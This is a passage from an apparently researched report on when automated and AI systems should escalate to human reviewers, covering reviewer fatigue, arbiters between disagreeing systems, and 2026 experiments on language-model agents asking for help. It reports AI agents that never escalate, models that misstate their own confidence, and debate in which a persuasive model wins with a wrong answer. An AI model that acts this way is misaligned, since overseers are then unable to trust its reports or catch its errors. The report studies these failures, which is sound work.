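A fixed review cost also doesn't account for the fact that, when a team is busy, each additional case delays every case behind it. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, add this delay to the cost of a review. In their model, the system escalates when the expected cost of an error is at least the review fee plus a "shadow price", the future cost of making the queue one case longer. Suppose a review costs €5 and an error €20. Without delay, the system escalates when its confidence is 75% or lower. If the queue is long enough that another case causes €3 of delay, the review effectively costs €8 and the threshold falls to 60%.

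Wang and Rachev prove that the shadow price never falls as the backlog grows, so when the backlog is long, the system should let the machine decide some cases that it would escalate if the backlog were short. This helps minimize the total cost, but a customer's chance of a human review then depends partly on how many other people are waiting.

The opposite adjustment applies when the machine becomes less reliable, for instance because fraudsters have changed their methods. More cases then need review, and as the queue grows, each review adds more delay. In the model, the system should still escalate more if the added risk of errors outweighs the harm from longer delays. Wang and Rachev assume this condition holds and argue that it is typical where errors do far more harm than delays.

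No escalation threshold can make up for too few reviewers. If an organisation's safety standard requires people to review 22 cases an hour on average and they can handle only 20, the queue grows without limit. To avoid this without breaking its standard, the organisation must hire reviewers or accept fewer cases. *SARC* describes a similar choice that arises as soon as the expected wait exceeds the time in which someone can still undo the action. The designer can then add reviewers, escalate fewer cases, or block or refuse the action.

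Human reviews also produce information that can improve the algorithm. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) models a platform whose algorithm learns from human decisions about posts. The algorithm learns only from the posts it sends to a person, and a backlog of reviews delays that learning. A platform that escalates very few posts to save money may therefore be slow to discover that its algorithm is wrong.

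### Reviewers who tire

Wang and Rachev's reviewers work at a steady pace and make no mistakes, however long the queue. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, instead models a reviewer whose attention runs out. A program called a guard scores the risk of each action that a coding agent wants to take, and escalates those above a threshold. The reviewer's reliability, meaning the probability of catching a dangerous action, depends on the number *n* of earlier escalations:

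*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)).

*C* is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews up to which the reviewer catches everything. Each further review lowers reliability by two percentage points, down to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25, reliability is 80% after 35 reviews, 50% after 50, and 20% from 65 onwards.

An invented example shows how escalating more actions can do harm. An agent proposes 100 actions in a day, ten of them dangerous, and the guard ranks nine of those ten among its 25 riskiest. If the guard escalates nothing, all ten go ahead. If it escalates the riskiest 25, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches nine and one gets through. If it escalates all 100, the reviewer's reliability averages about 56% over the day, so four or five dangerous actions get through if they are spread evenly.

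Escalating everything is harmful here because the last 75 actions contain only one dangerous one, and reviewing them leaves less attention for the other nine. Fatigue alone would not produce this result. If the guard's scores were unrelated to danger, more escalation would still help on average, because even an exhausted reviewer catches one dangerous action in five.

Turan ran the model on 125 agent actions, 83 of them dangerous, and varied the escalation rate.

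| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions that get through at the best rate | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, the best escalation rate lets through about 35 of the 83 dangerous actions, compared with about 47 when the guard escalates everything. At the best rate, the reviewer sees 80 actions, and reliability is at its floor for only about the last 15. With full escalation, reliability is at its floor for about 60 actions.

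These figures come from a simulated reviewer with an assumed fatigue curve, so they are not estimates of real failure rates. Turan acknowledges that the harm from full escalation follows directly from the assumed curve. If the curve were flat enough, escalating everything would be best again. The simulation also overstates the reviewer's accuracy at the start, which it sets to perfect, and understates it after a break by allowing no recovery.

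The guard was also weak. Turan deliberately chose many hard cases, such as disguised deletion commands, and the guard could avoid missing dangerous actions only by escalating nearly all the safe ones. One person labeled which actions were dangerous, and three simulated reviewers with different attitudes to risk agreed only moderately on those labels. The model gives good reason to doubt that more review is always safer, but it does not justify adopting 64% as a target.

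### Following a reviewer through the day

Turan's guard uses one threshold for the whole session. A system could instead send hard cases to a fresh reviewer and keep more of them as the reviewer tires. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, built such a system and called it FALCON. Their simulated reviewers first warm up and then tire. After *n* cases, accuracy is

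- start + (peak − start) × (*n*/*a*)² during the warm-up, which lasts *a* cases
- floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + e^(*k*(*n* − *b*))) afterwards, where *b* is the midpoint of the decline and *k* its steepness

In one example, a reviewer's accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and can fall no lower than 70%. Over a session of 200 cases, accuracy would peak after 10 cases, fall to 85% after 75 and be close to 70% after 125.

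FALCON decides who handles each case based on the case itself and how many cases the reviewer has already handled. An easy case sent to the reviewer in the morning leaves them slightly more tired for a hard case in the afternoon. The system learns to account for this by trial and error over many simulated sessions. It receives a reward for each correct final answer and a penalty if the reviewer's share of cases falls outside a set range, such as 55% to 65%.

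Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four earlier methods on four image datasets, averaging accuracy over different divisions of the work between person and machine. FALCON was the most accurate on all four. It beat the next-best method by three percentage points on everyday images (74.0% against 71.0%) and by about one on slides of colon tissue (84.1% against 83.2%). When the methods trained on the reviewer's particular pattern of fatigue, FALCON led by five points if reviewers tired rapidly and by less than one if they stayed alert.

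All these reviewers were simulated, although one test used a decline that other researchers had measured in radiologists. The simulation also leaves out factors that matter in practice. Every case is equally tiring, and reviewers never recover during a session. Their chance of a mistake depends only on workload, not on how difficult the image is.

Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, estimate a reviewer's current reliability from whether recent answers were right, instead of prescribing a fatigue curve. The best rule is the same as Mozannar and Sontag's, except that the reviewer's probability of being right changes over time. The method can handle a reviewer who gets worse all morning and recovers after lunch.

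The drawback is that someone must quickly establish whether the reviewer's answers were correct. For a refusal of medical care, that may take months or never happen. The system also learns about the reviewer only from cases it defers, and otherwise keeps the last result it observed. If it stops sending cases to a tired reviewer, it cannot detect when the reviewer has recovered. Sending the reviewer an occasional routine case might solve this.

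### Stopping partway through a task

The models above make one choice per case, but an agent working through a long task could escalate at any step, and it gathers evidence about its chances of success as it goes. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) treats this as a problem of when to stop. In that paper, a small language model hands over to a stronger one rather than to a person, but the same calculation could apply to a human helper.

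The small model starts with an estimated chance of success and updates it after each step, using signals such as how uncertain it was about the next word. Suppose the chance is 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1. A signal that is twice as common in failed attempts as in successful ones halves the odds to 0.75 to 1, or a 43% chance. A second such signal lowers it to 27%. Shaikh stresses that raw uncertainty is only evidence. The system has to learn from past attempts how strongly each signal predicts failure.

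At the last step, the threshold is *q* − c_l/c_w, as for any fallible reviewer, with *q* now the stronger model's chance of being right. Earlier on, finishing the task also costs computing time. If the only choices were to escalate now or carry on to the end, the threshold would be

*q* − c_l/c_w + (cost of the remaining steps)/c_w.

This rule escalates too early because it leaves out a third choice: continuing for one more step and then deciding. Waiting doesn't raise the expected chance of success, but it can reveal whether help is needed. Shaikh finds the best thresholds by starting at the last step and working backwards, comparing the loss from escalating with the expected loss from waiting at each step.

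The difference was large in his simulation, which had 40 steps and a stronger model that was right 90% of the time. The simple rule started with a threshold of 82.8%. Since the small model began with a 60% chance of success, the rule escalated many tasks almost immediately and 68% in all. The better rule kept its threshold between 2% and 8% until the last step, when it jumped to 75%. It escalated only 40% of tasks and used less computation, yet its accuracy was 96.0%, compared with 93.4% for the simple rule.

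Such low thresholds make sense only because waiting in this model uses few resources and does no harm. An agent that sends e-mails or moves money could do damage while it gathers evidence, so it would still need the separate trigger for irreversible actions.

Miscalibration is a problem here too. Shaikh proves that, for the simple rule, the expected loss at any step is at most c_w times the average error in the estimated chance of success. The worst cases are failures that look like successes. When he gave 30% of the failing tasks the signals of successful ones, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The escalation rate also fell, from 47% to 37%, even though the system needed more help.

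Shaikh also ran a small test with two real models on 257 programming tasks. The small model solved 62.3% alone. With escalation partway through, the pair solved 74.7% while generating about as much text as the small model had alone, because abandoning hopeless attempts saved enough text to offset what the stronger model added. Letting the small model finish before deciding took about 40% more text for similar accuracy. The test used a single fixed threshold, so it did not try out the backwards calculation. Any threshold would have left some tasks unsolved, because the stronger model also failed 43 of the 97 tasks that the small model failed.

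## Why two automated systems that disagree need a third party

When the insurer's two programs disagreed about Anna Weiss's rehabilitation, Mark Hale decided between them. Automated systems that disagree may not always need someone in his position. AWS's *AGENTREL04-BP01 Implement the arbiter agent pattern for coordinated multi-agent systems*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, warns that agents that coordinate among themselves produce deadlocks and conflicting actions at scale. Some disputes do lead to these problems, but a fixed rule, a vote or a safe default can settle many others.

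### Detecting an error and locating it

If two programs should give the same answer and don't, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement does not show which. It is still a useful warning. The original 737 MAX flight software could not give such a warning because it relied on a single sensor at a time.

Sometimes a warning that two systems disagree is enough, without a third party to settle the disagreement. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two examples. On the Airbus A310, two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected after a short delay. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, signals turned red whenever two programs disagreed. Neither system had an arbiter, because the aircraft's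 crew could fly and land safely with backup procedures, and a stopped train could wait while someone looked for the fault.

Weiss's case has no safe default like a red signal, so somebody has to find out which program is wrong. If the insurer refuses payment for now, she may lose the bed, and otherwise it may pay for twenty days of care she did not need.

A third program can help by voting. Suppose three programs answer yes-or-no questions, each is wrong 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong only if at least two are, which happens in 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of cases. Some hospitals similarly use a third reader for disputed scans.

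A third party can also be useful without knowing which system is right. Suppose the furniture shop keeps its orders on two servers, one active and one ready to take over, and the cable between them breaks. Each server stops receiving messages from the other and cannot tell whether the cable or the other server has failed. If both carry on, the shop ends up with two conflicting sets of orders, which engineers call "split brain". If both stop, the shop goes offline even though both servers still work.

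The usual way to prevent split brain is to add a small third machine, called a witness, that votes for only one server. That server then has two of the three votes and continues, while the other stops. The witness stores no orders and does not compare the two copies. If it fails, the two servers still form a majority as long as they can communicate. Always favoring the first server would also prevent split brain, but the second could then never take over if the first failed.

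### An arbiter that gives two different rulings

The witness works only if it does not promise its vote to both servers. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) examines what happens when any member of a group, including its leader, may send different messages to different members. In the paper, a commanding general sends an order to his lieutenants, and some of the generals may be traitors. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

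Three generals cannot achieve this if one may be a traitor. Suppose the commander is an arbiter and the lieutenants are the insurer's two programs. Program 1 receives the ruling "pay", but program 2 reports having received "refuse". Either program 2 is faulty or the arbiter sent two different rulings. Program 1 receives the same messages in both cases, so it cannot tell them apart. It must follow "pay", since the arbiter may be sound. Likewise, program 2 must follow "refuse" if that is what it received. A faulty arbiter can therefore make two sound programs do opposite things.

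In general, a group needs at least 3*m* + 1 members to withstand *m* faulty ones, so it takes four to withstand one. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant passes what he received to the other two, and each follows the majority of the three values he has. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two true copies of the order, a majority of his three values. If the commander sends three different orders, all the lieutenants end up with the same three values, find no majority, and retreat by default.

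For a single order, withstanding one traitor takes four generals and nine messages, and withstanding two takes seven generals and 156 messages. If one reliable party counted the votes, three generals would be enough to outvote one traitor among them, so the fourth is needed only when there is no counter that everyone can trust.

Unforgeable signatures remove the limit. If the arbiter signs its rulings, the two programs can show each other what they received. Two contradictory signed rulings prove that the arbiter is faulty, and both programs can then switch to an agreed default. For the insurer, signing rulings would be far easier than adding more programs.

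This guarantees only that the working members act alike. Lamport and colleagues point out that if a faulty radar supplies meaningless readings, their method ensures that every computer uses the same meaningless reading.

### When the voters make the same mistakes

The 2.8% in the voting example is correct only if the errors are independent. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption by having students at two American universities write 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. The programs had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers then ran each program on a million random tests and compared its answers with those of a 28th program that had already passed several million tests.

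Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But on some tests, as many as eight failed together. If every program had failed independently on a full 1% of the tests, the chance of this happening even once in a million tests would have been about 1 in 5,000. Knight and Leveson had suspected that people working separately make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem. When they asked the programmers which parts were hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

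Advocates of the method objected, and the two researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The experiment shows that separate development doesn't guarantee independent errors, but it used one problem and mostly inexperienced programmers, so it can't show how strongly errors coincide in other software. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very high levels of reliability that the most critical systems need. Observing a joint failure that occurs once in a billion hours would take an average of more than 100,000 years of running.

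Cost also used to limit voting, since *N* versions of a program cost about *N* times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions again because language models make them cheap. But versions from one model, or from models with similar training, seem likely to share more errors than versions written by 27 students.

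Even modest overlap in errors makes a majority vote much less reliable. Suppose the three programs are each wrong 10% of the time, but half of those errors come from questions that all three get wrong. The majority is then wrong in about 5.8% of cases instead of 2.8%. Adding more programs of the same kind cannot bring this below 5%.

Discussion before the vote can spread errors further. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examined six systems in which AI agents act as medical specialists, discuss a case and agree on an answer. In 98.42% of 14,400 cases, agents repeated their initial views instead of re-examining the evidence. In 28.76%, the final answer relied more on an agent's assigned role than on evidence, and in 5.11% the group overrode a correct minority. Reliance on roles rose from 35.30% at the first attempt to combine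 the agents' views to 68.75% at the third, though cases that need three attempts may also be harder.

An AI auditor counted these failures and was too strict. In a test sample, medical experts rejected 48 of the 200 failures it flagged, so some of the true rates are probably lower. Still, a doctor who sees six agents agree should not treat their agreement as six independent opinions.

### Two pricing programs without a limit

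Systems can also destabilise each other when neither is wrong about anything. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes how a member of Eisen's laboratory looked for a textbook on fly development and found two new copies on Amazon, the cheaper one for $1,730,045.91. Both sellers were evidently using pricing programs. Once a day, the first program set its price at 0.9983 times the second seller's. Some hours later, the second program set its price at 1.270589 times the first seller's.

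Each round therefore multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.2684. Over 20 rounds, that compounds to an increase of about 116-fold (1.2684²⁰). The more expensive copy peaked at $23,698,655.93, which a price of $134.97 would reach in about 51 days at this rate.

Both rules made some sense on their own. The first seller wanted to be slightly cheaper than the competition. Eisen guesses that the second didn't own the book and needed a margin to buy the first seller's copy if an order came in. The problem arose when the two pricing factors were multiplied together. If their product is above 1, prices grow without limit, and if it is below 1, they shrink towards zero. Neither seller could have discovered this by checking only their own program.

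But the growth stopped without an arbiter. Somebody eventually noticed, the first seller's price fell to $106.23, and the second seller's program applied its usual multiplier and lowered its price to $134.97. A maximum price in either program would have stopped both much earlier. An arbiter that set both sellers' prices could have done the same, but would also have ended the competition between them.

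### Bots that undid each other's edits

The case for an arbiter seems stronger with Wikipedia's editing programs, known as bots. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) counted reverts, edits that undo someone else's contribution, in 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010. On English Wikipedia, bots reverted other bots an average of 105 times each over the ten years, compared with 3 times for humans. Some pairs of bots reverted each other for years. However, bots edit much more than people do, and reverts were a smaller share of their edits. The researchers suggested that the conflicts arose because bot owners had no formal way to coordinate. Taha Yasseri, one of the researchers, calls the result surprising in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Our knowledge of how automated agents interact is rather poor*, because these bots, unlike the booksellers' programs,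 shared the same rules and goal.

Geiger and Halfaker (2017) replied in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* that most of these reverts were not conflicts. For example, when an editor renames an article, a bot updates the links to it. If another editor restores the old name months later, a second bot changes the links back. The log then shows one bot reverting another, although both did what people wanted.

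In March 2013, a bot called Addbot removed 146,614 contributions by other bots in 20 days. A committee of editors had approved the job because a new central database had made the old links redundant, but the earlier study's method would count it as an enormous fight. Newcomb and Mangane later examined four bots in *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?* and also found no conflict, though some malfunctioned.

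Geiger and Halfaker did find a few cases in which bots worked against each other:

| Bots | What happened | Cause | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnomieBOT and CyberBot II | 396 reverts, including 41 on one page in four days | A bug made CyberBot II delete references it should have repaired | Its developer switched it off and fixed the bug |
| Mathbot and FrescoBot | 41 reverts in two and a half years | The bots wrote the same links in different ways | A developer changed the code after someone pointed out the problem |
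| RussBot and Cydebot | Pages moved back and forth between two categories | An administrator updated the instructions for only one bot | RussBot's developer removed the outdated instruction |
| Mathbot and several link-fixing bots | Mathbot kept restoring links that the others had replaced | Two groups of editors wanted different things from the same lists | The editors reached a compromise after two months and 17,500 words of debate |

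In the first three cases, no disagreement remained once a person noticed the problem, so those bots needed better monitoring rather than an arbiter. The fourth was a dispute between people that no improvement to the software could have settled. The editors eventually agreed that the main lists would follow Wikipedia's general guidelines and that the mathematicians would keep separate lists for their own work.

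### Disputes about facts and disputes about aims

The answer to a factual dispute does not depend on what anyone wants. If the insurer's programs disagree about whether Weiss can climb stairs, a physiotherapist can test her. More evidence, a better sensor or a vote among independent sources may also help, and the arbiter can be a machine.

Suppose instead that both programs have the facts right, but one is designed to avoid unnecessary stays and the other to avoid harm to patients. They may disagree about whether six more days are worth the cost. A third program can't discover the answer, and a vote would only show how many programs of each type the insurer had installed. Someone with the authority to choose between the two goals has to decide.

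That person can set a precedence rule in advance, so a dispute about aims doesn't always need an arbiter when it arises. Collision-avoidance units on two converging aircraft, for instance, follow a fixed rule if they choose incompatible manoeuvres. Such a rule is quick and predictable, but it doesn't catch the favoured side's mistakes. If recommendations to pay always prevailed at the insurer, for example, nothing would stop a program that started recommending payment for everyone.

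Another option for quantities is to average them. If one program recommends 10 days and the other 20, the average is 15, which is only 5 days off if either program is exactly right. But one absurd value can ruin an average, since 10 and 1,000 days give 505. The median of three values avoids this because a single extreme value cannot move it beyond the other two. Neither method works for a choice between paying and refusing, and splitting the difference can be worse than either option, since a patient who needs either no stay or 20 days gains little from 10.

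Who has the authority to decide depends on who runs the systems. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three settings. In the first, a single organisation governs all the agents and can impose a rule on them. In the second, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules. In the third, agents meet on the open internet, with no central authority. The insurer is in the first setting, so it can appoint Hale itself. The booksellers were closer to the second, since they shared Amazon's marketplace, but the platform's rules evidently did not stop a textbook from being listed at $23 million.

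### Who checks the arbiter

An arbiter is another component that can fail. If Hale needs a supervisor to correct his mistakes, the supervisor may need one too, and so on. The economist Leonid Hurwicz devoted his Nobel lecture to this old problem of who guards the guardians.

One way to avoid an endless chain is to have the parties check each other. Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, call an arrangement "peer *k*-oversight" if, for every harmful outcome, at least *k* agents could each have prevented it. An agent counts only if, at some point, it had a strategy that would have avoided the harm whatever the others did.

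In one example, six factories dispose of waste in turn. Each can reach two of three lakes and must dump one load into one of them. Four loads kill the fish in a lake. One agent controls the first three factories and another controls the last three. Only two of each agent's factories can reach any given lake, so if either agent puts one load into each lake, no lake receives more than three. The fish die only if both agents fail, so the arrangement provides two-oversight without an arbiter. If each agent failed 10% of the time and the failures were independent, harm would occur in at most 1% of cases.

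Mohsen and Naumov prove that if any division of control can achieve *k*-oversight, a division among just *k* agents can, and they give an efficient procedure for finding one. The guarantee covers only what agents can do, not what they will do. Two agents built on the same model might fail together, as Knight and Leveson's programs did. Someone must also define harm beforehand. If one agent's owner wants to save the fish and the other's wants the cheapest disposal, peer oversight provides no way to choose between them.

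The other way out is to declare one ruling final, even though it may be wrong.

### Arbiters for AI agents

AWS's design uses an arbiter agent that stays inactive until another agent requests a ruling, because routing every interaction through it would slow the system down. Its policies use a priority order when agents compete for a resource, confidence scores when their decisions conflict, and instructions for undoing an action when an agent has broken a constraint. Conflicts the arbiter cannot resolve go to a person.

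Priority orders are precedence rules, so in those disputes the arbiter only applies a choice that people have already made. Using confidence scores is riskier, because an overconfident agent would win disputes it should lose. An arbiter that waits for a request would also miss conflicts that nobody notices, such as the one between Mathbot and FrescoBot, which reverted each other for more than two years. AWS recommends tracking which pairs of agents conflict most often, but this too covers only the conflicts that the system registers.

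When agents belong to different companies, their owners have to choose an arbiter together. *ADRP* (Stone, 2026) proposes a protocol for disputes over purchases that AI agents make from each other. It is a draft for the internet's main standards body that expired in October 2026. Under the protocol, owners sign an agreement that names a pool of arbitrators before they deploy their agents. Agents can flag problems, but only their owners can file a dispute.

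The draft has code settle questions of fact, such as whether a signature is valid or a timestamp is out of order, and arbitrators settle questions about terms, such as whether a delivered report is good enough. The line is hard to draw, though, and the draft assigns the question of whether an agent exceeded its instructions to code in one place and to arbitrators in another.

Suppose a buyer disputes a $600 order in the protocol's middle tier. The buyer pays a $60 fee, refunded if the buyer wins, and a panel of AI arbitrators has four hours to rule. Human arbitrators handle disputes above $1,000 and have 24 hours. Either side can appeal once, at one and a half times the original rate, to a panel of five whose decision the protocol makes final.

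If the arbitrators miss their deadline, the buyer gets a refund. This protects buyers from indefinite delay, but it also gives them a reason to want the deadline missed. Neither buyer nor seller controls the arbitrators, but the company behind the draft selects the pool, so both sides depend on a business with its own interests.

### Disagreement as a reason to escalate

Using a second system to trigger escalation costs less. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (Sharma, 2026) tested this on 60 difficult transactions from a simulated payment service, half of them fraudulent. A conventional classifier scored each transaction, then an AI agent investigated it and wrote an explanation. The classifier was right in 43 cases (71.7%) and the agent in 39 (65.0%). They disagreed in eight cases, and the agent was wrong in six of those. Its explanations were often coherent even when it had replaced a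 right answer with a wrong one.

The agent could also have escalated cases but never did, so Sharma devised a rule that escalates a case when the agent and the classifier disagree and the classifier's score is fairly decisive. The rule selected two of the 60 cases, and the agent was wrong in both. However, Sharma designed the rule after looking at these same cases and describes it as exploratory.

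The rule also does worse than simpler ones on this sample. It accepts the agent's verdict in the other 58 cases, so even if a reviewer decided both escalated cases correctly, only 41 of the 60 decisions would be right. Always following the classifier would get 43 right, and sending all eight disagreements to a perfect reviewer would get 45 right.

No rule of this kind could do better than 45, because in the remaining 15 cases the classifier and the agent agreed on the wrong answer. The agent saw the classifier's score before reaching its verdict, so their agreement was not independent confirmation. A company that relies on disagreement to find errors should also have people check a sample of cases where its systems agree.

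### Debate or joint resolution before a judge

An arbiter may know less than the systems whose dispute it settles. Researchers who study how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves have proposed debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. They hope that a lie is harder to defend than to refute, but a persuasive model can win even when its answer is wrong.

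*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares debate with a cooperative alternative, in which two models look for the exact point on which their disagreement depends and either may adopt the other's answer. After at most five turns, a judge reads the exchange and decides. The test used 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which two models had disagreed and one of them was right. The judges were small language models, and all the models are at least a year behind today's best.

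| What the judge received | Judge's average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No help | 19.6% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| Separate advice from both models | 57.0% |
| An attempt at joint resolution | 62.1% |

Joint resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of models, judges and question sets. Its advantage was 21.3 percentage points for one pair of models and 4.3 for the other. With stronger judges, debate was ahead by about three points, perhaps because those judges could learn from the arguments.

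A precedence rule that always followed the better model in each pair would have been right on 64.6% of the questions, slightly more on average than any of these methods. But nobody can be sure beforehand which model will be better on a new set of questions, and for one of the two pairs, joint resolution did better than this rule.

The judge also rarely changed the outcome. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and one of the judges accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607. When the models agreed on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an "agreement trap", the judge almost always accepted it. This happened in roughly a third of the disputes, even though one of the models had started with the right answer every time. The original disagreement reliably indicated an error, and the discussion removed that signal. A system that uses joint resolution should therefore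 show the judge both initial answers and record which model changed its answer, and why.

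## Experiments on whether AI agents ask for help at the right time

The AI agent in Sharma's fraud test could have escalated any case but never did. Other experiments in 2026 studied this choice more systematically, using tasks for which the researchers knew when an agent should ask. Most of the models tested asked too rarely or misjudged when to stop, although newer models do much better on at least one of the tests.

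### How readily models escalate

*Act or Escalate?*, the source of the cost-based threshold, also measured the thresholds that eight language models use in practice. The models had to predict recorded human decisions, such as whether a guest cancelled a hotel booking, a lender approved a loan, or readers called a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer preferred.

Each test had two turns. In the first, the model read a case and made a prediction, usually with a hint about how reliable such predictions are. The hint might be that lenders approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. In the second, the model saw its own prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate.

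All eight models escalated less when the hint indicated higher accuracy, but their overall escalation rates differed widely. To compare the models, the researchers fitted a straight line to each one's escalation rates and took the accuracy at which the line crossed 50% as its threshold. The last column below uses the cost formula to show how serious an error would have to be to justify each threshold.

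| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of an error that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 reviews |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 reviews |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11.1 reviews |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 reviews |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Above 100% | No cost is high enough |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% | No cost is high enough |

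A threshold can be above 100% because it is calculated from a fitted line. Suppose a model escalates 90% of cases at 60% accuracy and 70% of cases at 90% accuracy. The line falls by 20 points for every 30 points of accuracy, so it would reach 50% only at an accuracy of 120%. Such a model would probably escalate most cases even if the hint gave its accuracy as 100%.

Model size did not predict caution. The larger Qwen model escalated more readily than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini escalated less readily than the smaller GPT-5-nano. A company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would move from a model that escalates as if one error were as bad as 11 reviews to one that escalates as if it were as bad as two, without anyone having chosen that change. None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the prompts did not specify how much weight to give errors or reviews. Each threshold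 is also only a summary, since some models' escalation rates rose and fell irregularly.

### Confidence without a hint

The researchers also removed the hint, so that a model had to rely on its own confidence. They then inferred the model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. If it escalated 30% of cases, for example, they used the accuracy stated in the hint when it had escalated 30% before. This estimate was higher than the model's real accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case (66%). This indirect method assumes that a model treats its own confidence in the same way as a stated figure.

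Overconfidence and willingness to act were largely separate. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest average estimate of its own accuracy, 97%, while the models' actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%. Yet it was also one of the two models whose thresholds for acting were above 100%.

GPT-5-mini's average estimate of its own accuracy was 80%, close to its real accuracy of 78%. But its estimates were up to 38 points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments. A company would therefore have to check calibration separately for each kind of decision.

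### Stating the costs

To try to correct the models' thresholds, the researchers told them that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, which makes 75% the best confidence threshold for acting. They also let the models reason longer before answering. The table shows how often each model made the right choice between acting and escalating.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
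| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen needed both changes. More reasoning alone improved its predictions, but also made it escalate less and act in too many cases. Each change helped GPT-5-mini on its own, perhaps because users cannot switch its reasoning off completely.

*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) found even less response to penalties for asking in a simulation of a robot arm. When the arm failed at a task, a model had to either act on its own diagnosis or ask a person what had gone wrong. The penalty for asking ranged from one to ten times the penalty for a retry. For failed grasps, the two models studied most closely should have stopped asking once the penalty reached about five times that for a retry.

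None of the six models adjusted how often it asked for help as the costs required. Three asked every time, whatever the cost, while another asked in fewer than 30% of cases even when asking cost the least. The models' stated confidence was also unreliable. One model reported 50 out of 100 for every failed grasp, and another reported 100 even when it answered that nobody could determine the cause. These were small open models, so the results are weak evidence about the best current ones.

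### Fine-tuning on the arithmetic

*Act or Escalate?* found that fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) worked better than instructions. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of taking the accuracy from the hint and then comparing the expected cost of acting with the cost of a review.

The trained model made almost no mistakes, even on the film ratings, which were not in its training data. But when the researchers removed the hint, its score fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it used a made-up accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%.

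Even the 84% figure overstates the model's ability, because at many error penalties an invented accuracy estimate still leads to the right choice. If an error counts as much as 50 reviews, the model should act only when it is at least 98% likely to be right, so it escalates whether its estimate is 75% or 85%. If an error counts as much as 4 reviews, the threshold is 75%, and the invented estimate almost always favors acting. In that case the model made the right choice only 48% to 68% of the time. Training had taught it to use an accuracy figure but not to estimate its own accuracy. Someone would need to measure how often a refund agent is right on each kind of request and give it that figure.

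### Noticing that something is missing

An agent can also need help because its instructions are incomplete. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. They took tasks that leading models could already solve and created three to five gaps in each by removing necessary details or making them ambiguous or contradictory. One task asked for the number of "quick pit stops" in a racing database without defining "quick".

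The agent could ask a simulated person questions. Another language model compared each question with a list of the gaps. If the question matched a gap, the model returned the stored answer. Otherwise it replied "irrelevant question".

Many gaps became visible only during the work. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could look at the databases, but 11% when it could only read the tasks. An agent that has to ask all its questions before starting would therefore miss most of the gaps.

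Trinh and colleagues score the questions with a measure called Ask-F1. It combines precision, the share of questions that match a gap, with recall, the share of gaps that the agent asks about:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which each match a different gap. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%. Its Ask-F1 is then 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / 0.88, or 14.5%, whereas an ordinary average would be 44%. An agent that found the same four gaps with five questions would score 80%.

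The next table shows how many tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts, first with all the information and then when it had to ask for what was missing.

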